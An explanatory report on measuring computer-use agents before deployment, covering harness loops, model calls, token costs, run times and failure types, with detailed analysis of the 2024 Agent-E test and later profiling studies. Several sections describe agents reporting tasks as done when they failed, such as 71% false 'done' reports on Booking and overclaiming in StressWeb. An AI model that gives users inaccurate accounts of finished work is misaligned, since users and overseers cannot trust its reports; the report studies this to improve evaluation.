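# Reporting time, cost and failure type for computer-use agents before deployment

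## How a computer-use agent works and what can be measured in a run

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a browser or desktop roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "book a table for two on Friday at seven", and the agent works through the website to carry it out. Because it needs only the visible interface, it can use almost any program with windows and buttons, including old office software that can't be automated any other way. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) gives two main reasons for wanting such agents: they can take over repetitive work, and they can let people with disabilities run a computer through plain language.

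Developers usually describe an agent's performance by its success rate, which is the share of runs that a grader accepts as fully complete. A run is one attempt at a task, and a task is one instruction with a defined goal. Success rates are easy to compare across products, but they leave out how long the user waited, what the run cost, and what the agent told the user when things went wrong. The software that operates the agent can record all of this.

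### The loop, followed through one booking

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs other software, called the harness, to operate a computer. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* compares the harness to a pair of hands. The harness sends the model the instruction and a screenshot, and the model replies with one or more actions, such as a click at a given pixel position. The harness carries out the actions and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model's reply contains no actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes the same cycle and calls it the "agent loop".

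Some harnesses send page text as well as screenshots, or instead of them. The text may be the page's underlying code or its accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, boxes and labels. The choice affects speed and price. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, working from the page's code is faster than working from screenshots but uses more tokens.

This invented run shows how the restaurant booking might go with a harness that works from screenshots. Each exchange follows the pattern in the two companies' guides.

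| Model call | What the model sees | What it asks the harness to do | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the instruction | Take a screenshot | 1 |
| 2 | Home page | Click "Reservations"; screenshot | 2 |
| 3 | Booking form | Click party size; press "2"; click Friday; screenshot | 4 |
| 4 | List of free times | Click 7:00; screenshot | 2 |
| 5 | Contact form | Click the name box; type the name; press Tab; type the phone number; screenshot | 5 |
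| 6 | Summary page | Click "Confirm"; screenshot | 2 |
| 7 | Confirmation page | Nothing; it writes a final message to the user | 0 |

### Steps, tool calls and model calls

A model call is one request to a language model, and a tool call is one action that the model outputs for the harness to perform. The booking takes seven model calls and sixteen tool calls. A step is one cycle of observing the screen, deciding and acting. The booking has five steps if the tester leaves out the opening screenshot and the closing message, or seven if the tester includes both.

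A run can have more tool calls than model calls because current models can return several actions in one reply, which Anthropic calls a batch action. A developer can limit the model to one action per reply. The same sixteen tool calls would then require seventeen model calls, including one for the closing message, and the user would have to wait for all of them.

Conversely, some harnesses make several model calls in a single step, as in two open-source agents described by Abhyankar and colleagues. In Agent S2, a large model plans the next move, a smaller "grounding" model turns that plan into screen coordinates, the harness acts, and the large model checks the new screenshot to see whether the action worked. Each step therefore takes three model calls, in addition to one retrieval call at the start of the run. Agent S2 performs one action per step, so the ten clicks and keystrokes of the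 booking would take about thirty model calls. In the other agent, GTA1, the planner generates several candidate actions in parallel and a judge model picks one. A buyer who reads that an agent "finished in ten steps" therefore learns very little about the number of model calls unless the harness is also described.

### Tokens, time and the record of how a run stopped

Providers bill text and images in tokens, the small units that make up the model's input and output. According to Anthropic, a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 input tokens, and the definitions of the computer-use tools add about 4,500 tokens to every request. More importantly, the model keeps no memory between calls, so a simple harness resends the whole history each time. In the booking, the harness takes six screenshots but sends 21 in total, because it sends one with the second call, two with the third, and so on up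 to six with the last.

That comes to 21,000 to 38,000 tokens of images and 31,500 of tool definitions, excluding text. At $2 per million input tokens, the price for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in an example configuration from the UK's AI Security Institute, this input would cost between 10 and 14 cents. Discounts for repeated input (caching) and dropping old screenshots both lower the bill, though dropping screenshots has drawbacks on some models. A run with twice as many model calls can cost well over twice as much.

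The time a run takes can be measured in at least two ways. Wall-clock time is what the user experiences, from the instruction to the end of the run. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, the institute's guide to capping runs in its evaluation software, distinguishes this from working time, which leaves out waits such as those for a busy model server or a person's approval. The booking could easily include a wait for approval, because OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before it submits anything to a third party. A cautious agent would therefore pause at "Confirm" until the user answered. Working time is the fairer basis for comparing two models, but wall-clock time is what matters to the person making the booking.

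The harness can also record why each model call ended and why the whole run ended. Each call returns a stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists values that include an ordinary finish, a request to use a tool, a reply cut off at its length limit and a refusal. For the whole run, Anthropic's software kit for building agents provides a closing record with the final text, token usage, cost, number of turns (passes through the loop) and a label of success, turn limit, budget limit or error.

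The "success" label is easy to misread. Anthropic's sample loop for computer use treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the task and doesn't check whether a table exists. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had worked without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate it after each step. This is sensible advice, but it makes the run longer if the harness would otherwise have batched several actions together.

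### Who decides that a run succeeded

Neither the harness's label nor the agent's own message can establish whether the task succeeded, so someone or something else has to check. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Testers establish the outcome in three ways, illustrated here by three benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents) that recur throughout the research. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on websites that testers host themselves, which are working imitations of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. *OSWorld*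 (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole desktop, with 369 tasks in real applications such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and Chrome.

Once written, a script is the cheapest way to grade a run. For tasks that change something on a site, WebArena's programs inspect the site's underlying data, for example to see whether the agent placed an order. OSWorld has task-specific scripts that read files, settings and application data after the run. Where the right answer changes from day to day, the script fetches the current value during grading. A script for the restaurant booking would look for a reservation for two on Friday at seven. This works when the tester controls the site, but on a real restaurant's website the tester usually has no access to the reservations database.

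The remaining options are to have a person or another model judge the run. The study by He and colleagues relied mainly on human graders, who saw every screenshot and action and gave a yes-or-no verdict. It also asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, for the same verdict based on the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots. GPT-4V agreed with the human graders 85.3% of the time. Many evaluations combine methods. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used scripts for most checks and GPT-4 to decide whether a freely worded answer matched the reference. Scripts, people and models all make mistakes as judges, and auditors have found enough of these mistakes to change published scores.

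A verdict of this kind also does not record how the agent reached the result. Following WebArena, He et al. counted a task as a success whether or not the agent's steps were optimal. A booking that took seven model calls and one that took seventy would score the same, provided the second stayed within the limits.

### How a run can end

The run succeeds if the agent reserves a table for the right evening and reports the reservation correctly. It can also end in an admitted failure, which researchers also call a self-aware failure. For example, the restaurant has no table at seven, or the form keeps rejecting the phone number, and the agent tells the user that it could not make the booking. Some test environments give the agent a formal way to signal this. According to *Just Do It!?* (2025), a run in OSWorld continues until the agent returns DONE or FAIL, or reaches the maximum number of steps.

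The agent may instead book Saturday, or miss an error message under the "Confirm" button, and still report that everything is arranged. This is an oblivious failure, and in the harness's log it looks the same as a success, with an ordinary stop reason and a final message saying the task is done. To detect it, you need an independent check of the outcome. To distinguish it from an admitted failure, you also need the final message, because a script that finds no reservation will mark both runs as failed. An evaluation that stores only pass or fail loses this difference, though the user would notice it on arriving at the restaurant.

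A timeout is a run that the harness stops for reaching a limit on time or steps. Testers need such limits because an agent can get stuck repeating an action that will never work, and each repetition costs money. UK AISI's software can also cap messages, model calls, tokens and spending. It still scores runs that hit a limit, nearly always as incorrect.

The tester chooses the step limit, and the choice affects the result. In tests by He and colleagues, the limit was 15 steps, and a retry after a failed action counted as a step. Abhyankar and colleagues allowed Agent S2 up to 50 steps and GTA1 up to 100. An agent that needs 20 steps to finish a task fails under the 15-step limit but may succeed under the other two, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its step limit.

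Limits can also stop a run after the agent has acted but before it has told the user. If the harness had allowed the booking only six model calls, it would have clicked "Confirm" and stopped before the model could write its seventh and final reply. The user would have a reservation but no message saying so. A script checking the database might well mark the run as a success, and a user who tried again would make a second reservation.

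The remaining runs are early exits, which end before reaching a limit and without a finished result. The browser may crash, the model may refuse the request, or the agent may hand control back because the site requires proof that a human is present. The developer may have intended this handover, but it still leaves the user with part of the work, and testers have to decide in advance how to count it.

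### What the success rate leaves open

Before giving such an agent to users, a developer or buyer needs to know more than its success rate. This hardly mattered when success rates were very low, because an agent that fails most of its tasks is not ready for users, however quick or candid it is. The *OSWorld* site, maintained by the benchmark's research group, XLANG, still lists the original 2024 result, in which the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. By September 2026, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, several developers were reporting above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the same test. An agent that scores this well is a plausible product, and whether anyone should use it starts to depend on measurements other than success rate.

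The tasks have grown longer too. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) average more than 250 agent steps, up from fewer than 30 in the first version. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the median time a person needs for one of its 108 workflows is about 1.6 hours. In runs that long, a failure that surfaces at the end may take an afternoon longer and cost a good deal more than one that surfaces early. Xu (2026), in the survey *AI Agent Systems*, recommends reporting cost and latency (the delay before a system responds) alongside the success rate, because they help determine whether anyone can deploy an agent. Anthropic's documentation warns that computer use may be too slow compared with a person, and advises developers to use it for work where speed is not critical.

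One agent can be more useful than another with the same success rate. For example, two hypothetical agents each complete 80 out of 100 restaurant bookings. The first gives up on each of the other 20 within a minute and says so, and those users call the restaurant instead. The second spends ten minutes on each of its 20 failures and then falsely reports that the table is booked.

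## The 2024 test that reported four measures together

In July 2024, six researchers at the company Emergence AI published a test that could have distinguished those two booking agents. In *Agent-E*, Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues (2024) graded their own browser agent, also called Agent-E, on four measures: its success rate, how often it detected its own failures, how long successful and failed runs took, and how many model calls it made. They believed they were the first to report the last three for a web agent.

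Agent-E is long out of date. It completed 73.1% of the WebVoyager tasks, while Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a system that reached 98.5% in March 2026. The test still matters because the case for reporting the four measures together began with it, and its published numbers are detailed enough to show what a reader can work out from them.

### Reasons for distrusting the success rate

Abuelsaad and colleagues complained that most earlier studies reported only success rates. One objection, taken from Kapoor and colleagues, was that language models behave differently from run to run, so a developer can often raise an agent's score just by letting it try again. A success rate alone doesn't show the extra time and money this takes.

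Their other reasons concerned the people who would use the agent. Speed matters most when someone is waiting for the result. They thought it worth reporting even though it also depends on things outside the agent, such as the network connection. Cost matters too, and they used the number of model calls as a stand-in because providers often change their prices. An agent that recognises a failure can tell the user, suggest another route, or ask for a demonstration of the task to learn from.

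This last reason led to the distinction between self-aware and oblivious failures. One of the paper's examples of a self-aware failure is Agent-E's message that it can't describe a picture because it has no way of analysing images. An agent fails obliviously if it puts the wrong product in the cart without noticing.

The WebVoyager paper had already described both kinds of failure in its own agent. Some runs ended with a plausible answer that contained a hidden error. In others the agent stopped early but said in its answer that the task was unfinished. But the paper sorted failures by technical cause, so a reader couldn't tell how often the agent had misled the user.

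### The agent and the set-up

Agent-E divides the work between two roles, both played by OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. A planner breaks the instruction into smaller jobs and hands them one at a time to a browser navigation agent, which carries out each job and reports back in writing. The navigation agent starts every job with an empty history and works from the page's code, without screenshots. It can request just the page's text, just its buttons and input boxes, or everything. After each click or keystroke, the harness describes what changed on the page, such as a menu opening.

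This arrangement keeps very long pages out of the planner's input. The raw code of YouTube's homepage, for example, is about 800,000 tokens. But the planner gets little information about the page beyond what the navigation agent passes on.

Five human evaluators split the 643 WebVoyager tasks, taking 125 to 130 each. They ran each task once, from India, during office hours there. A run passed only if the agent completed every part of the task, and the evaluators recorded a reason for each failure. People also sorted the failures into self-aware and oblivious.

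Several choices in the set-up affect the results. The researchers turned off Agent-E's ability to ask the user for help, so some runs that would have ended in a handover in a real product counted as failures. They added eight months to dates that had already passed. Their description of the set-up gives no limit on time or steps. Three of Agent-E's developers later helped audit the benchmark. Their paper, *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), reports that the 2024 test also counted a run as failed when a website was down or blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA (a test that the visitor is human). Some of the self-aware failures therefore reflect the websites' defences rather than any weakness in the agent.

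### Results overall and by website

Agent-E succeeded in 73.1% of runs (about 470), well above the best earlier results on the benchmark, which were 57.1% for the agent by He et al. and 52.6% for a text-only agent called Wilbur. Self-aware failures, which the agent reported, made up 14.1% of runs (about 91), and oblivious failures, which it did not notice, made up 12.8% (about 82). Successful runs took 150 seconds on average and failed runs took 220. The average run needed 25 model calls, 6.4 by the planner and 18.6 by the navigation agent.

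The averages hide large differences between websites. This table gives the overall results and those for six of the fifteen sites. The fourth column of figures, the share of "done" reports that were wrong, is calculated from the published percentages.

| Website | Success | Self-aware failure | Oblivious failure | "Done" but wrong | Successful run | Failed run | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
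| All fifteen | 73.1% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 14.9% | 150 s | 220 s | 25.0 |
| Booking | 27.3% | 4.5% | 68.2% | 71% | 183 s | 317 s | 36.4 |
| Google Flights | 35.7% | 57.1% | 7.1% | 17% | 244 s | 234 s | 53.8 |
| Amazon | 70.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 17% | 286 s | 246 s | 23.1 |
| GitHub | 82.9% | 12.2% | 4.9% | 6% | 104 s | 384 s | 21.5 |
| Google Maps | 87.8% | 12.0% | 0% | 0% | 127 s | 177 s | 22.9 |
| Wolfram Alpha | 95.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2% | 68 s | 94 s | 14.5 |

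Booking and Google Flights were the two hardest sites and had similar success rates. In *Our Agent-E SOTA Results on the WebVoyager Benchmark*, Akkil and Abuelsaad (2024) attributed the difficulty to menus and options that appear only after the user makes another choice, so that Agent-E's plan no longer matched the page. When the agent failed, it usually reported the failure on Google Flights but almost never did on Booking. Booking accounted for more than a third of all oblivious failures in the test, though it was one of fifteen sites with roughly equal numbers of tasks.

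Agent-E divides its work between a planner and a navigation agent, which helps to explain this. In *Multimodal Auto Validation For Self-Refinement in Web Agents*, Azam, Abuelsaad and colleagues (2024) reran Agent-E on the benchmark and found that on complex sites such as these, the navigation agent often failed to set a filter or date properly, while the planner treated the step as successful. That doesn't explain why Google Flights was so different. One possibility is that Booking shows hotels even when the filters are wrong, so the agent always has something to report, whereas a badly completed flight search may show nothing.

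Failed runs took longer than successful ones on thirteen of the fifteen sites. Abuelsaad et al. had expected this, since an agent facing a difficult task may try several approaches before giving up. Akkil and colleagues later saw the same pattern in OpenAI's Operator agent. The exceptions were Amazon and Google Flights. On Amazon, half of the failures were oblivious, and an agent that overlooks a requirement may finish early because it has skipped some of the work. This can't be the main reason on Google Flights, where most failures were self-aware, but the difference there was only ten seconds and could easily be chance.

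Some of these times come from very few runs. Each site had 40 to 46 tasks, so the failure time for GitHub is based on about seven runs and the one for Wolfram Alpha on two. The overall times also don't quite match the site figures. A simple average of the fifteen sites gives 143 seconds for successes and 209 for failures. Weighting each site by its number of successes or failures gives about 134 and 231.

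The number of model calls was a poor guide to how long a run took. Amazon had the slowest successful runs but fewer calls than average, although Abuelsaad et al. describe the two measures as consistent. Dividing the average run time by the average number of calls gives about 12 seconds per call on Amazon and a little over 4 on Google Flights. They point out that Amazon's homepage has more than twice as many elements as Google Flights', so the harness takes longer to simplify it and the model may have more text to read.

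### How often "done" was wrong

Someone who receives a message saying that the task is done wants to know how likely it is to be true. The success rate can't answer this, because it also counts the runs in which the agent admitted failure. The user has to leave those out:

Share of "done" reports that are wrong = oblivious failures ÷ (successes + oblivious failures)

For Agent-E this is 12.8 ÷ (73.1 + 12.8), or 14.9%, so about one in seven of its reports of "done" was false. An agent with the same success rate could have scored anywhere from zero, if it reported every failure, to 26.9%, if it reported none. The calculation assumes that the agent presented every successful run as done. This seems safe, because it would be odd for an agent to find the right answer and then report failure.

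On Booking, about 71% of the agent's "done" reports were false. That figure comes from only about 42 reports, so chance alone could move it by around 14 points in either direction, but even at the low end more than half were false. A developer who knew this might switch the agent off for hotel searches and leave it on for Google Flights, where 17% of "done" reports were wrong and a failure usually meant a wait of about four minutes followed by an apology. Across the other fourteen sites combined, about 10% of "done" reports were wrong.

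Overclaiming continued after the 2024 models. In *StressWeb* (2026), a benchmark that alters web pages to test how agents cope, agents claimed more successes than they achieved even on unaltered pages, and the alterations widened the gap.

### What a correct result costs when the agent can try again

A user whose run fails will often start another one, so the time that matters is the time until a correct result. The standard formula for this comes from research on optimisation algorithms, which also sometimes fail and have to start again. If *p* is the chance that a run succeeds, *T*s the average length of a successful run and *T*f that of a failed one, then

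Expected time to a correct result = *T*s + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × *T*f

The fraction (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* is the average number of failed runs before the first success. For Agent-E it is 0.269 ÷ 0.731, or 0.37, so the expected time per correct result is 150 + 0.37 × 220 = 231 seconds, about 54% longer than a successful run. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) show in *COCO* that the formula gives the same answer as dividing the total time spent on all runs by the number of successes. The same division gives 25 ÷ 0.731, or about 34, model calls per correct result.

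The figure of 231 seconds depends on some generous assumptions, including that somebody notices every failure instantly. In practice a person would have to check each "done" report, which for Agent-E means about 1.2 checks for every correct result. If each check takes a minute, the total rises to about five minutes.

Software could do the checking, but it makes mistakes. Azam and colleagues had language models judge whether Agent-E's runs had succeeded. Their most accurate judge, which read the planner's written log, agreed with a human annotator 84% of the time, but it passed about 30% of the failed runs as successes and rejected 11% of the successful ones. Abuelsaad et al. had written that it would be "trivial" to have a language model sort failures into self-aware and oblivious ones. Establishing that a run failed is difficult, but once someone has done that, the sorting probably is trivial,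 since the model only has to read the final message.

The formula also treats the tasks as equally hard. Hansen et al. warn that one much harder problem can dominate an average of this kind, and WebVoyager's tasks vary widely in difficulty. Applying the formula to each site separately gives 72 seconds for Wolfram Alpha, 11 minutes for Google Flights and 17 minutes for Booking. The average across the fifteen sites is 276 seconds and 43 calls, whereas pooling the site figures before applying the formula gives about 220 seconds. The pooled figure is too low because the calculation in effect follows a failed hotel search with a task of average difficulty, when the user still needs the hotel. Differences between tasks on the same site would raise the true figure further, and a task that the agent can never do would make it infinite.

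Results from Azam et al. suggest that an agent that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. They sent the runs that a judge had rejected back to Agent-E with feedback, and with the log-reading judge the success rate on 322 tasks rose from 76.2% to 79.8%. If retries were independent, meaning that a second attempt was as likely to succeed as a first, one retry should have raised the rate to about 87%, given the error rates they measured for that type of judge. The comparison is loose because the retry experiment used a newer model as the judge.

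Retrying is also safer in this benchmark than in real use. He et al. used only tasks that need no login, and in most of them the agent has to find something. An agent that has ordered the wrong product can't simply start again, and the formula leaves out the time needed to undo the mistake.

A developer could avoid the checking by having the harness retry only when the agent reports failure. The process would then end the first time the agent reports "done", whether or not the result is correct. Still assuming independent retries, 73.1 ÷ (73.1 + 12.8), or 85%, of tasks would end correctly, after an average of about 197 seconds and 29 calls. This estimate is less sensitive to differences in difficulty, since calculating it for each site and averaging also gives 85%. The other 15% of tasks would end with a wrong result that nobody had flagged. Automatic retries would barely help on Booking,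 where the share of tasks ending correctly would rise from 27% to 29%. On Google Flights, it would rise from 36% to 83% if retries were independent.

### What the published averages leave out

Abuelsaad et al. published averages without any measure of spread. An average of 220 seconds could mean that nearly every failure takes three or four minutes, or that most take one minute and a few take half an hour. Someone setting a time limit would need to know which is true. Hansen et al. note that expected times of this kind depend heavily on when unsuccessful runs stop, so a time limit would have changed Agent-E's figures.

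The 2024 test reported separate times for successful and failed runs but not separate counts of model calls, so readers can't tell how many calls the failed runs used. It also didn't report separate times for self-aware and oblivious failures. Those times would have shown whether the agent typically struggled for a long time before making a false claim, in which case a long run could serve as a warning, or made the claim quickly and confidently.

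The test also did not report token counts. The number of calls is a reasonable substitute when the same agent does similar work, but a call that includes a long Amazon page costs more than one that includes a short Wolfram Alpha page. Converting 25 calls into dollars requires knowing how much text went in and came out.

### Who graded the runs, and on which tasks

The company was testing its own agent, and the published account doesn't identify the five evaluators. Each task had only one annotator, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. Annotators can disagree considerably on these tasks. When He et al. had three people grade the same 300 runs, their Fleiss's kappa before discussion was 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Akkil et al. later wrote explicit success criteria for a revised set of tasks, gave each run to two reviewers, and reached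 95.9% agreement.

Grading mistakes probably make an agent look better than it is, because a hurried evaluator is likely to record an oblivious failure as a success. If Agent-E's evaluators missed one in five oblivious failures, the true rate of such failures would be 16% rather than 12.8%, and nearly 19% of the agent's "done" reports, rather than 15%, would be false.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) independently tested Agent-E, with at least two annotators grading each run. The agent completed 28.0% of 300 tasks on 136 websites, which shows how much the success rate depends on the choice of tasks. The result isn't evidence of lenient grading by the company's evaluators, because the tasks were harder, the underlying model was GPT-4o, the agent was limited to 25 steps, and the researchers told it not to use Google Search.

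WebVoyager's tasks were fairly easy. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. Akkil et al. estimate that about 15% of the original tasks hardly need a web agent, because a model could answer from memory or with one search. They also criticise moving old dates forward by hand, as the Agent-E team had done, because the number of calendar clicks depends on how far away the date is. Easy tasks would tend to raise the success rate, shorten the average run and reduce the number of calls, so none of Agent-E's four figures is a good forecast for a different set of tasks.

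Abuelsaad et al. considered the success rate, the times and the 25 calls together, and called Agent-E promising but "not practical for production use-cases". The company's announcement, which Akkil and Abuelsaad published the same month, gave the success rate for each of the fifteen websites and left out the other three measures.

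## Profiling studies: where the time and money go

Agent-E's developers timed whole runs, so they could tell that hotel searches were slow but not which part of the work slowed them down. Researchers find that out by profiling an agent, which means recording the time and tokens that each part of a step uses. In a study presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, Abhyankar and colleagues profiled Agent S2 and GTA1, two open-source agents that make several model calls per step. They ran both on 39 OSWorld tasks, about a tenth of the benchmark, using GPT-4.1 for Agent S2 and o3 for GTA1, both OpenAI models from 2025.

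### Where the time goes

Almost all of the time went on calls to the large models.

| Part of the work | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the next move | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Checking the last action (reflection) | 33.6% | – |
| Choosing between candidate actions (judging) | – | 22.5% |
| Looking up similar past tasks, once per run | 3.1% | – |
| Finding the screen coordinates (grounding) | 3.9% | 1.8% |
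| Taking screenshots and performing actions | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Later steps took up to three times as long as early ones. Agent S2 and GTA1 both resend the history of the run with each large-model call, and the models spent more time processing this input than generating their replies. To create a user account with access to a single folder, Agent S2 needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, while GTA1 needed 54 steps and almost twice as long.

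Agents have since become faster. In *cua-speedrun*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, took an average of 90 seconds per task on 50 tasks selected from OSWorld. The published human median for the original benchmark is 112 seconds. Agent time, which covers model calls and the agent's own processing, still took up about 76 of the 90 seconds. The other 14 were spent performing actions and returning screenshots, including a fixed pause of about two seconds that gives the program time to respond.

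These pauses can add up to much more. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, measured an agent that took 666 seconds per OSWorld task, including 197 seconds outside the model calls. They point out that earlier efficiency studies overlooked waiting, and the breakdown by Abhyankar and colleagues has no category for it. The pause is a setting in the harness, and it ranges from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts, so two testers can get quite different times from the same model. On a phone, according to *PastForward* (2026), the model accounted for 77% of each step's time. The model's median time was 8.3 seconds, and the median wait for the next screen was 2 seconds.

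Removing the pause altogether can make runs slower and more expensive. In *cua-speedrun*, cutting the harness's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3 lengthened GPT-6 Astra's average run to 99 seconds and raised its cost from $0.53 to $0.91. The agent sometimes received a screenshot before the program had updated and had to request another. Su and colleagues had more success with a small model that monitors the screen and resumes the agent once the page has settled. This reduced the time outside model calls by a third, but shortened the whole run by only 8%.

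### What it costs to get stuck

The most expensive episode that Abhyankar and colleagues describe came from a simple request to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. GTA1's planner correctly chose to click the list of search engines on the settings page, but the grounding model kept selecting the row of tabs. Each time, the planner detected that nothing had changed and repeated the instruction. This loop lasted 18 steps, took 27 minutes and cost $8.47 before the planner abandoned that approach. The run contained nine other loops and failed when it reached the 100-step limit.

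Each repetition took about 90 seconds and cost 47 cents. If the harness had stopped the agent after three identical attempts, the loop would have cost about $1.40 and taken less than five minutes.

In about 23% of GTA1's failures, the agent had a correct plan but gave the wrong coordinates. In failed runs of more than 50 steps, the agent spent 66% of its steps in such loops. It got out of a loop 54% of the time, abandoned its approach 37% of the time, and ran out of steps the other 9%.

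Other agents also take longer when they fail. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that failed runs of EvoCUA-8B, a small open model, had about 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones. The ratio was about 2.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B, another small model. Failed runs also contained much more repetition.

### The average cost of a task

Abhyankar and colleagues report an average cost of $2.43 per GTA1 task, but the totals in their cost table for all 39 tasks imply a much higher average.

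| Model | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (o3) | $174.69 | $82.35 | $257.04 |
| Judging (o3) | $35.89 | $12.76 | $48.65 |
| Grounding (GTA1-7B) | $1.13 | $0.01 | $1.14 |
| All three | $211.71 | $95.12 | $306.83 |

Dividing $306.83 by 39 tasks gives $7.87 per task, more than three times the stated average. The table's arithmetic is correct, since multiplying the listed token counts by the listed prices reproduces every row.

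The stated average probably leaves out the input tokens, since output alone comes to $95.12, or just under $2.44 per task. The paper's cost split of 87% for planning and 13% for judging also matches output alone. With input included, the split is 84% and 16%. The better average to cite is therefore $7.87 per task. By that figure, the $8.47 loop cost slightly more than an average task from start to finish.

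### Why input grows faster than the number of calls

Input made up 69% of GTA1's bill, largely because the agent kept resending its history. Suppose that every call includes *b* tokens of fixed instructions and that each earlier step adds *d* tokens of history. The first call sends *b* tokens, the second *b* + *d*, the third *b* + 2*d*, and so on. Altogether, *n* calls send

Input tokens = *nb* + *dn*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

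If *b* is 3,000 tokens and *d* is 1,500 (roughly one screenshot), 10 calls send 97,500 input tokens in total and 50 calls send 1,987,500, about 20 times as many.

The cost therefore also depends on how the calls are spread across runs, which an average such as Agent-E's 25 calls doesn't show. If every run takes 30 calls, the formula gives 742,500 tokens per run. If half the runs take 10 calls and half take 50, the average is still 30 calls, but the average token use rises 40% to 1,042,500 per run. If the long runs are the ones that fail, they use 95% of the input tokens.

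The number of calls can be a useful guide when comparing two settings of the same agent, though. *cua-speedrun* tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at low and medium reasoning effort. It made 56 calls per task and cost $1.40 at low effort, compared with 32.5 calls and $0.59 at medium effort. Low effort therefore took 1.7 times as many calls and cost 2.4 times as much, which is the direction the formula predicts. The amount of text the model wrote would have been misleading, because it wrote less than half as much at low effort. At low effort, the model thought less before each action and then repeated actions that didn't work, which also made it slower (492 seconds against 268) and less successful.

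### Where the number of calls misleads

Comparisons between different agents are much less reliable. These three agents had the same average score, which includes partial credit, on the same 50 tasks in *cua-speedrun*.

| Agent and reasoning effort | Score | Rounds of actions | Time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 16.6 | 127 s | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 91.6% | 19.9 | 136 s | $0.66 |
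| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 7.1 | 127 s | $0.71 |

A round is one request to the harness, which may contain several actions. Gemini and Claude made only slightly more model calls than this, 18.5 and 20.6. A buyer who chose by number of rounds would pick GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the three. Model prices explain much of the difference in cost, but how an agent uses its calls also matters.

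At each step, GTA1 requests four candidate actions from its planner in parallel, and it can retry a call up to three times if it yields no valid plan. The four calls together take little longer than the slowest one, so counting calls overestimates the wait. But the provider bills for all four, so counting steps underestimates the cost.

A GTA1 step needs at least six calls to models of different sizes: four for planning, one for judging and one for grounding. Grounding is at most one call in six but accounts for less than half a percent of the cost, because the grounding model is small and receives only one screenshot.

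Wei and colleagues used this difference in price to make an agent cheaper. In their step-level cascade, a small model does the work by default, and two even smaller monitors read its recent reasoning and actions. One looks for signs that the agent is stuck, and if it finds them, a large model takes over. The other looks for points where the agent seems to have finished part of the task. At those points, the large model checks the screen and takes over if the work has gone off course.

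On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone averaged 25.4 steps and $0.88 per task. A cascade of EvoCUA-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about as many steps (26.2) but cost three quarters less ($0.22). Its success rate was also lower, at 55.4% compared with 58.1%. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives about $1.52 per completed task for Claude alone and $0.40 for the cascade.

In the same test, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, completed 60.1% of the tasks on its own at $0.13 each, so changing the large model would have saved more than adding the cascade. EvoCUA-8B on its own had the lowest cost per completed task, about five cents, but it failed on more than half of the tasks. Cost per completed task includes the money spent on failed runs but not the trouble they cause the user, so a report should also give the success rate.

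**Prompt caching.** Caching discounts reduce the cost of long runs below the formula's estimate. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (Lu, McAuley and Zhang, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 prices per million tokens of $5 for new input, $6.25 for input cached for five minutes, and $0.50 for input read from the cache. At the full price, input for the earlier 10-call run would cost $0.49, and input for the 50-call run $9.94. If the provider caches everything, they cost about $0.14 and $1.43. The longer run then costs 10 times as much as the shorter one, instead of 20, for 5 times as many calls.

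Caching also means that cutting tokens may not cut cost by the same proportion. CarryOn, which replaces old history with a compact record of finished work, reduced average token use on OSWorld 2.0 by 52%, from 40.1 million to 19.3 million per task. The cost fell by only 36%, from $36.83 to $23.62. Much of the removed input was probably cheap cached text, and CarryOn's own model calls added $3.11 per task. Simply deleting old history is riskier. On 40 of the tasks, an agent that kept only recent messages fully completed six, compared with nine for the unmodified agent.

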